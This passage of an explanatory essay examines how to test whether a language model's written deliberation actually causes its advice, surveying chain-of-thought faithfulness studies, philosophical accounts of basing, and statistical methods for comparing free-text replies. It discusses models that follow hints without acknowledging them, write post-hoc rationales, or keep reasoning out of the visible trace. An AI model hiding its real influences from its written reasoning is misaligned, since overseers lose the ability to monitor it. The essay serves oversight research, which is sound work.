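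Necessity is a separate requirement because a trace can be sufficient and complete without affecting the advice. If an assistant recommends a trial period to everyone, a reader of its traces can always predict its advice, and the nurse's message doesn't improve the prediction, but changing the traces has no effect. A trace can also be necessary but incomplete, if the paragraph on savings affects the advice but the brother's remark also affects it without passing through the trace. If the deliberation ends evenly balanced and the assistant picks an option at random, the trace is complete but not sufficient, because neither the trace nor the message predicts which option it picks.

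Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is right with one exception. A perfectly sufficient trace is always complete, because it leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the message to remove. In their experiments, sufficiency and completeness can still diverge because they use a separate model to measure sufficiency.

To measure necessity, one of Jia and colleagues' methods stops the model from drawing on the trace when it answers, and uses KL divergence to calculate how far the answer probabilities move. They tried it on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models acting as judges found an acknowledgment of the hint's influence in 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues expected Qwen, as the more faithful model, to score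 higher on necessity, but it scored lower. They conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable on its own.

Two other explanations are possible. A hint puts an answer in the question, so a model might recover that answer with the trace blocked even if it normally relies on the trace. The measure would then show that the model could answer without the trace, not that it hadn't used it. A trace can also mention a hint but have little influence on the answer, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found. A measure based on how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes at each token did give the expected order, but it adds up the responses over all the tokens in the trace, so a long trace could score highly because it is long.

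### Five conditions for advice

These properties treat the trace as a single block. They can't distinguish an assistant that responds to the nurse's savings from one that responds to a thoughtful tone. The experiments described so far suggest five more specific conditions, although none of the papers proposes them as a set:

- The advice changes when the deliberation changes.
- The change follows the content of the deliberation, not its length or tone.
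- The advice moves in the direction that the altered reason supports.
- The change doesn't come from copying an altered verdict line.
- Whatever sways the advice appears in the deliberation.

The placebo case meets only the requirement that the advice change with the deliberation. The advice must also change in the direction the deliberation supports. If the auditor changes "eight months" of savings to "eighteen" in the trace, the partnership becomes less risky, so the advice should move towards accepting it. If the assistant instead tells the nurse to decline, perhaps because the mismatch with her message made the whole plan look unreliable, the sentence affected the advice without serving as a reason for it.

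Barez and colleagues propose a related test, in which an assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. That test detects whether an assertion affects the answer, but not whether the effect is sensible. In the hiring study by Macar and colleagues, for example, remarks that a candidate might be overqualified slightly raised his chance of an interview.

The condition about verdict lines applies when the auditor's edit changes the verdict line itself or leaves an old one in place for the assistant to copy. It doesn't rule out a reason that affects the advice by leading the assistant to write a new verdict.

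If the brother's remark sways the advice without appearing in the deliberation, the deliberation may still have affected the advice. An auditor looking for hidden steering should therefore require that influences appear in the deliberation, but one who only wants to know whether the deliberation mattered doesn't need that requirement.

### What makes an edit a fair test

Philosophers of causation define intervention in a way that explains why tone and verdict lines cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, roughly one that comes from outside the system under study. *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011) adopts a fuller definition from James Woodward. To test whether *X* causes *Y*, the experimenter's action must change *X*, must not affect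 *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*, and must not have a cause that affects *Y* by such a route.

If *X* is the assistant's view of the nurse's savings, many edits break the second of those rules. Replacing the paragraph with dots also removes its style, a clumsy insertion may prompt the model to correct it, and adding a verdict line gives the model an answer to copy.

### Having a good reason without using it

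Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines that relation as the one that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, gives the example of a juror who has excellent evidence that a defendant is guilty but believes it because a coin landed heads, so her belief isn't based on the evidence.

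Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer is a harder case. Because of a card reading, the lawyer comes to believe that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it and recognises that the argument works. But his emotions about the case are so strong that only his faith in the cards can sustain the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, because the cards alone fixed the belief.

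The deliberation in the nurse's trace may resemble the lawyer's argument. It could be sound, and could justify a trial period to anyone who reads it, even though a stock recommendation produced the advice. Even if Lehrer is right that such an argument can justify a belief, it doesn't follow that the argument caused the belief. Goldman's point is more relevant here because the auditor is asking whether the deliberation caused the advice.

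### Two reasons, each enough alone

The requirement that the advice change with the deliberation runs into trouble when reasons are redundant, as when the nurse's savings and her mother's care are each enough for a trial period:

| | Care paragraph kept | Care paragraph removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings paragraph kept | Trial period | Trial period |
| Savings paragraph removed | Trial period | Accept the partnership |

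Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the four corner legs or the centre leg alone would hold it up.

In McCain's example, Sally has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true. Either her reasons or her wishful thinking would be enough to sustain the belief. On his account, a tester may first set the other cause to any value within its redundancy range, meaning any value that leaves the belief unchanged. If removing the reasons then changes the belief, they were an actual cause. In the table, removing the care paragraph leaves the advice unchanged, so the auditor may remove it first. Removing the savings paragraph then changes the advice, so the savings were an actual cause. Reversing the order gives the same result for the mother's care.

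Sally's wishful thinking also resembles the direct path, such as a habit of recommending trial periods. McCain holds that a belief rests on a person's reasons only if those reasons would be enough to sustain it without any other direct cause. Jia and colleagues' completeness test comes close to this requirement. They stop the model from drawing on the prompt when it answers, and compare the result with its normal answer. If the assistant still recommends a trial period, the deliberation is enough by itself. But they found that this measure depends heavily on how certain the model is, which makes it hard to interpret when the model is nearly sure of its answer.

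Deliberation that would be enough by itself to produce a piece of advice may still have played no part in producing it. Turri gives a baseball example in which Curt Schilling pitches and the Red Sox win while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Had Schilling not pitched, Martinez would have pitched and won, but he made no difference to this victory. Turri uses the example against Marshall Swain, who holds that a belief can rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had not.

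The deliberation could be a backup, as Martinez was, that would lead the model to recommend a trial period if the habit failed. Tests that compare only the final advice could not distinguish this backup from a reason that actually contributed. To do that, the auditor would need evidence of what happened inside the model on the original run, such as whether the advice was already settled before the model wrote about the savings.

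### A check that finds nothing wrong

Suppose the assistant leans towards a trial period from the start, then works out that the nurse's eight months of savings would cover one. Deleting that passage leaves the advice unchanged, but the passage isn't idle in the way Martinez was. It is more like a pharmacist's check that finds the prescribed dose correct. The patient receives the same tablets with or without the check, but the pharmacist would have stopped a wrong dose.

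Whether such a check made a difference depends on what it is compared with. If the check finds that the savings are enough, the advice is the same as it would have been with no check, but it might have been completely different had the check found that they were not enough. Deleting the passage only compares the check with no check, so it misses this influence. A researcher can test for it by changing "would cover a trial" to "would not cover a trial".

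Reversing the advice this way wouldn't prove that the assistant really checked the savings, because it might follow any statement about them, including one it writes regardless of the facts. The auditor also needs to change the savings in the nurse's message to two months' worth and see whether the assistant now writes that they are not enough. Then she should ask for advice on the two-month version with no deliberation. If the assistant still drops the trial period, it could take the savings into account without writing out the check. If it drops the trial period only when it deliberates, the check does causal work, because it changes the advice on the two-month version even though it didn't change the advice on the original.

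Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional view on which a person's belief is based on a reason if they would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. An assistant that would withdraw its recommendation if the savings were too small meets this standard.

But another of Turri's objections to Swain suggests that a disposition like this can exist even when the influence actually ran the other way. Turri's character Mallory observes that one thing is true and infers a second from it because she believes the two always go together, so her second belief is based on her first. But if she had held the first belief without the observation, the second would have led her to it, so the second wrongly counts as a reason for the first under Swain's theory.

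An assistant could make the same kind of inference by settling on a trial period and then writing that the savings must be enough to cover it. If the auditor later altered that sentence, the advice might change, even though the conclusion produced the sentence in the original trace. A real check of the savings should give the same result whichever option the assistant already favoured. After steering, Cox and colleagues' models sometimes failed to meet this standard and wrote false premises.

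The requirement that the advice change with the deliberation should therefore cover changes to several reasons at once, and checks that come out differently.

### The right reason by the wrong route

A reason can also cause a conclusion in a way unrelated to its being a reason. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief, but it isn't his reason for it. *On deviant causal chains* discusses Donald Davidson's similar case about action. A climber realises he could save himself by loosening his hold on a rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it without choosing to.

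The nurse's mother could affect the advice in a similar way. Caring for her two days a week leaves the nurse less time to rescue a struggling business, which is a reason for caution. But the mention of a parent who needs care might instead shift the assistant into a gentle, cautious style, and a trial period suits that style. Deleting the paragraph about her would make the advice bolder in either case, so the test of direction can't distinguish between the two.

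A closer edit might show whether the advice depended on the nurse's time or on the mood. The auditor could keep the mother's condition and the sympathetic wording but write that a sister has taken over all the care. The advice should then become bolder if it depended on the nurse's time, but stay cautious if it depended on the mood.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to rule out such deviant causes. McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes seeing Sylvia because it acts through the spilled tea. But this also excludes the early steps of ordinary reasoning. If the assistant infers from the savings that the nurse couldn't survive a slow first year, and from this that she should try a trial period, the savings are no longer a direct basis for the advice. McCain replies that the conclusion still depends on the earlier step through the later one. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness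 in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, raises the restriction as one of two problems for McCain's account. The restriction also wouldn't help with the nurse's mother, since there may be no written step between the paragraph and the cautious advice.

Ru Ye's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. The auditor would find this hard to apply, because the assistant may write "so a trial period is safer", but that sentence could be post-hoc like any other.

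Turri's solution is easier to test. He requires the reason to cause the belief in a way that manifests a cognitive trait, meaning a stable habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances. He also sketches an extension to machines, in which a coffee machine malfunctions and catches fire, and the fire happens to brew a perfect pot. The machine doesn't get credit for the coffee. We can therefore apply the account to an assistant without settling whether it has beliefs. In a survey of work on acting and believing for reasons, Blake-Turner notes that causal theorists in both areas have begun to handle deviance by appealing to dispositions.

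A stable disposition should show up as a pattern, while a single reversal after one edit could be a quirk. An assistant that weighs savings should become more willing to recommend the partnership as savings rise from two months to eight to eighteen, for other people as well as the nurse.

But a stable habit can be a bad one. Turri counts fallacious patterns of inference among cognitive traits, so an assistant that reliably becomes cautious at any mention of a sick parent would be manifesting a trait too. On one reading, McCain's account is stricter because it includes recognising a valid rule of inference among a person's reasons. Someone who reaches the right conclusion by an invalid rule then doesn't base it on those reasons. It seems better for the auditor to treat whether the mother's illness determines the advice and whether it should as separate questions. A regular response to the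 illness settles the first, and someone who understands the nurse's situation should judge the second.

### Is the reasoning in the text at all?

These conditions assume that the text of a trace is a sensible place to look for reasoning. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. He compares three hypotheses: reasoning happens mainly in the model's changing internal states, it happens mainly in the written trace, or most gains come from extra computation. He finds the most support for internal states, citing evidence that they can predict a correct answer before it appears in the text and that changing them can improve reasoning without any written trace.

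Before favouring the written trace, Wang would want an experiment that holds the amount of computation fixed while changing the content of the text. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, and extra computation without that content should not have the same effect. The model's internal state also shouldn't already determine the answer before the model processes the text. These conditions overlap with the requirement that advice follow the content of the deliberation, but they add one about timing.

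Wang presents his view as a working hypothesis and allows exceptions for tasks that can't be done without the written steps. The contrast between text and internal states is also less sharp than his title suggests. A trace can affect the answer only by changing the model's internal states, so finding the decisive computation there doesn't show that the trace had no effect. The nurse's deliberation could have helped shape those states, and Wang accepts that a trace may sometimes alter them.

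The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they couldn't solve unaided, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as an email that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser.

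METR estimated how likely each model was to decode a clue without writing a trace. If the chance was 1% or less, it classed the clue as requiring a trace. In 21,272 runs with such clues, it found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors. Models often did not mention trivial clues.

The result depends on what METR counts as faithful. Under its relaxed standard, a trace is faithful if it either contains every major step or acknowledges the clue, so a trace can pass while misdescribing where the idea came from. In one invented example, a model passes even though it performs the clue's calculation and attributes it to a dream. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. To make the models use the clues, METR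 also used a prompt it calls rather unnatural, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

Even so, another language model, given only the problem, the trace and the output, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs in which no clue was used. It did almost as well on clues that a model could use without a trace. How well this detection works probably depends on the subject. A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem looks suspicious without a valid derivation, but advice to arrange a trial period looks reasonable after almost any deliberation about a risky career move.

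### When an omission is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava defend traces on different grounds, arguing that leaving out an influence can make a trace incomplete without making it unfaithful. To test this, they sampled each model 128 times per question. Among the traces that led to the hinted answer, they estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With 16 traces and the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was metadata or black squares marking an option, extra samples hardly raised the chance.

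They take the rise as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But some rise is almost automatic. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The other 87% of traces would still omit the influence, and the nurse normally sees only one trace. The result shows that the model can mention the influence, but not that a particular trace left it out for lack of space.

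In a further test, researchers trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer for at least half of the traces they could examine that had not mentioned the hint. Because the models answered without a reasoning trace, the result shows that the model relied on the knowledge in the step, but not that it relied on the written text.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is better evidence that an incomplete trace can causally affect the answer. It also shows that the effect depends on the type of hint. When metadata stated the answer directly, most of the hint's influence generally bypassed the trace, but with the subtler black squares, more of it generally passed through. In the published version, they add that they don't claim all traces are faithful, only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. That seems right, and it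 supports treating the requirement that influences appear in the deliberation separately from the other requirements.

### Advice a model could give without deliberating

If the assistant would suggest a trial period even when it couldn't deliberate, the nurse's question is closer to METR's trivial clues than to the brainteaser. METR's three cases in 21,272 then offer little reassurance, because they concern tasks the models could not do without a trace. Wang's default is more plausible here, and the metadata results suggest that a readily available answer tends to bypass the trace. Neither shows that the assistant's answer bypassed its deliberation in her case, since the deliberation might still have been a second sufficient reason or a working check.

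The trace has more room to affect the assistant's advice if the advice it gives without deliberation varies widely or usually differs from the advice it gives after deliberating. METR found that models remained faithful on its relaxed standard in more than 97% of runs, even when they could decode the clue without a trace up to 70% of the time. But its clues had one correct reading, and the study gives no comparable figure for advice. An assistant might also weigh some considerations internally, as newer models do short calculations over filler tokens, so even difficult advice may not require written deliberation.

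A developer could make the deliberation necessary by design, in line with Wang's exceptions. One copy of the assistant would read the nurse's message and write the deliberation. A second copy would write the advice from that deliberation alone, with any verdict removed. The nurse's circumstances could then affect the advice only through the deliberation. But this would be a different system from the assistant she consulted, so its results wouldn't show whether the advice she received had depended on the deliberation.

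## How can a change in advice be measured when no answer is correct?

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher can immediately see whether editing the trace changed the answer, and can check whether the new answer is right. The assistant's reply to the nurse is several paragraphs long, with a recommendation, reasons and conditions. Two replies to the same message will differ in wording even if nobody has edited the trace, and there is no answer key for either.

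### What the correct answers were for

Researchers used correct answers in four ways in the original tests:

- As a score. Lanham and colleagues judged the filler and paraphrase tests by accuracy, asking whether dots raised it and whether rewording lowered it.
- To define a mistake. Writing 20% where the question says 24% is an error. Writing that the nurse's friendship would survive a failed business, where the original trace doubted it, is only a different judgement.
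- As a filter. Some researchers analyse only the traces that led to a correct answer.
- To compute what an edit should do. If 24% becomes 20% in the television example, the trace should lead to 6%. No calculation shows what advice should follow from a sturdier friendship.

Early answering is the easiest test to apply to advice because it uses the model's own answer after a full reasoning trace as the reference, whether or not that answer is right. The auditor only has to decide when two replies count as the same advice.

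Some measures based on probability also take the model's own answer as the reference. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of a trace, has the model write the rest again, and calculates:

score = ln *p*(original answer | original trace) − ln *p*(original answer | edited trace)

A score of 2 means that the edit made the original answer about seven times (*e*²) less likely. The score works well if the answer is a single word. If the answer is the whole reply to the nurse, its probability depends heavily on phrasing, and "try it for three months first" counts as a different answer from "start with a three-month trial".

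The scale used to measure a change in probability can also affect the result. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%. Resck and colleagues scored their edits with three metrics. When they replaced the trace with filler on knowledge questions, they found a significant trend across languages only with the change in log probability.

### How filtering by correctness biases a result

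Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what happens when researchers keep only the correct cases. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value and had a program compute the new answer. A model complied if it gave that new answer. Write *A* = 1 if the model complied and *C* = 1 if it had solved the original problem. Then:

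compliance among solved problems − compliance overall = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when compliance and correctness tend to occur together. The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it needs no assumptions about the model.

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems and complied on 507 of the changed ones. It complied on 299 (58.1%) of the problems it had solved, but on only about 43% of those it had failed. Keeping only the solved problems would therefore overstate its compliance by 7.4 points. Part of the gap between the two groups arose because the solved problems tended to have fewer operations, and the model complied more often on such problems. Pan and Pan could not explain most of the gap.

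Filtering raised the figure in all four models that made errors, but only two of the four gaps were individually statistically significant. Pan and Pan also counted missing answers as failures to comply, which enlarged the gaps. They edited the problem rather than the trace, so the experiment shows how a filter can distort this kind of score but not how much the models relied on their written reasoning.

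An auditor of advice can't filter by correctness, so she avoids this particular bias, but the formula applies to any filter. Suppose she discards replies without a clear recommendation, and the assistant hedges most when the savings in the edited trace contradict the nurse's message. She would then discard many of the runs in which the edit failed to produce a clear change, and the advice would look more responsive than it is. It would be safer to count "no clear recommendation" as a separate outcome.

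### Expecting a direction instead of an answer

For some kinds of advice, researchers can construct a standard to compare against. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to 6,022 German voters, based on their views on taxes, immigration and climate change and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared each recommendation with the party that had the smallest total distance from the voter on these issues, weighted by importance. The two matched for just under 70% of voters.

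The formula works because surveys had already placed voters and parties on the same numerical scales. A similar formula for the nurse would need numbers for how much a friendship is worth compared with a secure salary, and choosing those numbers would mean answering her question for her.

A weaker standard is enough for the auditor. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for evaluating models by how their answers to related inputs fit together, which often requires no outside source of truth. They describe two kinds of relation. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *g* for a change to it:

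invariance: *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

equivariance: *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*f*(*x*))

Invariance means that a change that shouldn't matter leaves the output the same. Equivariance means that a change that should matter produces a matching change, *g′*, in the output. Pres and colleagues write about inputs in general, but the auditor can apply both ideas to the trace. Under invariance, rewording the paragraph on the nurse's savings should not change the advice. The earlier condition, that advice move in the direction an altered reason supports, is a form of equivariance.

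The tester needs to know only whether eighteen months of savings strengthens or weakens the case for accepting, not whether the nurse should accept. She needs to check both that the advice changes when a relevant fact changes and that it stays the same when an irrelevant one does, because an assistant that recommends a trial period to everyone would pass every check of the second kind. She should also write down the expected direction before she sees any replies, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards why more savings might favour caution.

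### Six ways to score a written reply

| Measure | What the auditor records | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coded recommendation | Whether the reply favours a trial, accepting or declining | How strongly, and on what conditions |
| Forced choice afterwards | The option the assistant picks when told to name one | Whether the reply favoured any option |
| Expected item | Whether the reply mentions, say, a written agreement | Everything else in the reply, and often whether it is for or against the item |
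| Reasons and conditions | Which considerations the reply gives, and what would change its advice | Whether the recommendation itself changed |
| Embedding distance | How far apart software places the meanings of two replies | The direction of a change, and often a reversal |
| Blind judge | Whether a reader who doesn't know which trace was edited calls two replies the same | What changed, and in which direction |

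The coded recommendation seems the best main measure, because it corresponds to what the nurse would do and shows which way the advice moved. Its weakness is that some advice could fit more than one code. For example, "Accept, but take three months' unpaid leave from your job first" could count as accepting or as a trial.

Recording the stated conditions helps with such cases, but the assistant may copy reasons from the trace into its reply. If the edited trace gives the savings as eighteen months, the assistant may mention eighteen months and still recommend the same thing as before. A change in the stated reasons shows that the edit affected the reply, but not that it affected the advice.

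An expected item is easiest to score when a reply would almost always include it, such as Einstein in the lists of famous people that Hao and colleagues studied. Advice rarely includes such a predictable item.

Forcing a model to choose between fixed options removes the need to code its answers, but may create a preference that wasn't there. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarises conflicting evidence on this. In one study, models' forced choices became closer to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labelling of options. Another found that cultural alignment effects grew stronger without fixed options, and a third found that the two formats mostly agreed. In a spot check of six free-text answers from GPT-4, five favoured neither side, which a forced choice would have hidden. However, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that small changes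 to the prompt heavily influenced models' open-ended opinions as well as their multiple-choice ones.

Embedding distance takes little compute, but here, as in resampling, it can make a reversal look like a repetition. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual notion of similarity between texts is mainly about topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98.

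### How far to trust the judge

A language model usually codes the replies, because there are too many for people to read. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of coder. Young took 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open models had switched its answer to match a hint, and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A set of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models also checked the traces where the patterns had found none, the share rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

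The choice of coder also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the patterns and panel, and seventh with Sonnet. The disagreement was worst for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to defer to someone's opinion. The two coders agreed on 56.5% of those cases, but they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, given how often each said yes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

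κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 883 of these cases, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgment and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Random errors would be split more evenly. Young explains that the patterns count any mention of the hint, while Sonnet looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer.

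These coders were judging traces, but an auditor faces the same problem when deciding whether two pieces of advice match. One judge might compare only the recommended option, while another might also compare its conditions. The auditor has to define a match first, and should then repeat the comparison with a second judge to see whether the result holds.

Checking the judge against people helps show when its scores can be trusted. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge scored how well sets of five answers agreed in meaning. On 100 sets, its score matched that of two human experts exactly 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. That may be good enough for an average over many replies, but not for judging a single pair.

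People may also disagree for good reasons. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compared gradings of 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Five answers reached a correct conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation, a case the grading rules did not cover. Two human examiners marked these answers high and one marked them low, and both readings were coherent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the human panel scored 0.36 and a panel of three language models scored 0.77, because the models converged on the majority reading. So even if several judges all code "accept, but take leave first" as accepting, another code may also be reasonable.

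Errors by the judge can hide a real change or create a false one. If a judge gives one reply in ten a wrong code at random, a shift of 35 points between recommendations will look like about 30. Biased errors are worse, so the judge shouldn't know which replies came from an edited trace, because it may look harder for changes in them. It also shouldn't see the deliberation, because it may code the trace's conclusion instead of the reply's recommendation.

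### Predicting advice from the deliberation

Another approach tests whether someone who reads the deliberation can predict what the assistant will say in a similar case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied it to questions with a fixed set of answers and left open-ended text to later work, because a reader can't be expected to guess which of many acceptable replies the assistant will give.

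In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split an explanation into small units and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a new, related input. If the assistant's explanation leads to four suggestions and only two appear in its advice to another nurse in the same position, the precision is 2/4, or 0.5.

The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, on news summaries and on medical suggestions, which are a form of advice. With a chain of thought, precision was 0.81 for the summaries but only 0.51 for the medical suggestions. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the model that split up the explanations did so correctly 96% of the time for news but 57% for medicine. Also, only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained every detail that the explanation relied on.

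Explanations that the model wrote after its output scored slightly higher than chains of thought, at 0.89 for news and 0.59 for medicine. So an explanation can help a reader predict the output even if it played no part in producing it. As a check on their method, Limpijankit and colleagues also showed the model the old explanation while it generated the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. The model followed the explanation completely when shown it, but its medical suggestions matched only about half of the explanation when it wasn't.

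Hase and Potts (2026) use another control in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They compare a language model that predicts the new answer from the trace with one that sees only the original answer. The difference shows how much the trace adds to the prediction. They restricted their questions to two options, so their scoring would need a method like Limpijankit and colleagues' to handle the nurse's reply.

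### The noise floor

Whatever the measure, the auditor needs to know how much the advice varies when she changes nothing. She can estimate this variation, called the noise floor, by measuring the difference between two batches of outputs sampled under identical conditions.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, made this comparison for financial advice. They gave seven models the profiles of 800 real households and asked what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. They varied only the household's answer to a question about its willingness to take risks, using its answers from two interviews two years apart. When the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they sent the same prompt twice, it moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The advice was clearly responding to the answer,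 and as Bakshi and colleagues point out, showing this required no view on what the right advice was. They edited the prompt rather than the trace, but the same comparison works for either.

When the advice is a choice between options, noise can change which option the model recommends. Suppose a model, asked the same question twice, recommends the same option 85% of the time. An experiment that compared one answer before an edit with one answer after it would find a change in about 15% of cases even if the edit had no effect.

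Such false changes can make up most of the changes a study counts. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) looked at problems that a Llama model had got wrong without a hint, and on which a hint then appeared to change its answer. When the model tried these problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them.

Some of the noise can come from coding the replies rather than from the replies themselves. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) separated the two sources by running the whole process five times for each person, then converting one piece of written advice into numbers five times. Most of the variation came from the model writing new advice, but the conversion added some. An auditor can do the same by having her judge code some replies twice.

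Turning the randomness off is not a good solution. Many systems have a temperature setting that, at zero, makes the model always pick its most probable next token. Pan and Pan set it to zero and still sometimes received different responses to the same request. Even if the setting worked perfectly, the auditor would see only one reply. If the assistant tells the nurse to decline in 30% of ordinary conversations, the auditor would want to know that, and a single reply would not show it.

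A repeated baseline measures how often advice changes by chance, but it doesn't measure the disruption that an edit causes. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied whether a model chooses to intervene in a conversation, found that raw flip rates greatly overestimated the model's dependence on its reasoning, because breaking the usual format was enough to change its behaviour. Compared with neutral filler, the content of partial reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. The auditor therefore also needs filler or placebo deliberation to measure disruption.

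### A statistical test for free text

If the auditor doesn't want to sort replies into categories, she can still test whether two batches differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose the following procedure:

1. Collect the same number of replies with and without the edit.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of replies within the unedited batch, and of every pair that takes one reply from each batch.
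3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle all the replies into two random batches and repeat the calculation many times.

If the edit made no difference, the real batches should look like any random division of the replies. The *p*-value is:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If nine of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, *p* is 10/1,000, or 0.01. With enough replies, even a trivial shift can produce a small *p*-value, so Rauba and colleagues also report the size of the difference.

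The test can detect only changes in advice that affect the similarity score. The paper measures similarity with embeddings, so the problem with negation applies here too. The paper acknowledges that a negative result means only that the test found no shift in similarity.

The test can also miss a change in advice because it compares pairs within the unedited batch only with pairs across the two batches. Suppose similarity depended only on the recommendation, and half the unedited replies recommended a trial while the other half recommended declining. Half the pairs within that batch would match. If the edit made every reply recommend a trial, half the pairs across the two batches would also match, so the test would find no difference. Adding pairs within the edited batch would reveal the change, because all of them would match.

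### The nurse's case in numbers

With coded recommendations, the comparison is simpler. Suppose the auditor samples 100 replies to the nurse's message under each of four conditions. All the counts in this table are invented:

| Condition | Trial | Accept | Decline | Distance from first batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original deliberation | 60 | 10 | 30 | – |
| Original deliberation, repeated | 55 | 11 | 34 | 0.05 |
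| No deliberation | 58 | 11 | 31 | 0.02 |
| Savings changed to eighteen months in the trace | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.35 |

The last column is the total variation distance. To calculate it, take the difference in each option's share, ignore the signs, add them up and halve the total. For the altered savings:

½ × (|0.45 − 0.60| + |0.45 − 0.10| + |0.10 − 0.30|) = ½ × 0.70 = 0.35

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Here it means that at least 35 of the 100 replies would need a different recommendation to turn one batch into the other. It doesn't show which way the advice changed, so the auditor also has to look at the counts. The number of replies that recommended accepting rose by 35, and a rise would be expected with eighteen months of savings.

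The repeated batch gives a distance of 0.05 by chance alone, but one repeat is only a rough guide to chance variation. If the true shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, two batches of 100 will be about 0.07 apart on average, and more than 0.15 apart less than one time in 20. Altering the savings produces a distance clearly above 0.15. Removing the deliberation does not, although a batch of 100 is too small to rule out a real shift of a few points.

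Comparing single replies would have given a very different impression. The chance that two replies from the unedited assistant recommend different things is:

1 − (0.60² + 0.10² + 0.30²) = 1 − 0.46 = 0.54

If an auditor compared one reply with the deliberation to one without it, for many nurses like this one, the advice would differ about 55% of the time. It would differ 54% of the time even if she changed nothing, so the 55% would not show that the deliberation decided more than half of the cases. If she altered the savings instead, the rate would be 65.5%, which makes a large shift in the advice look like a small rise above the noise.

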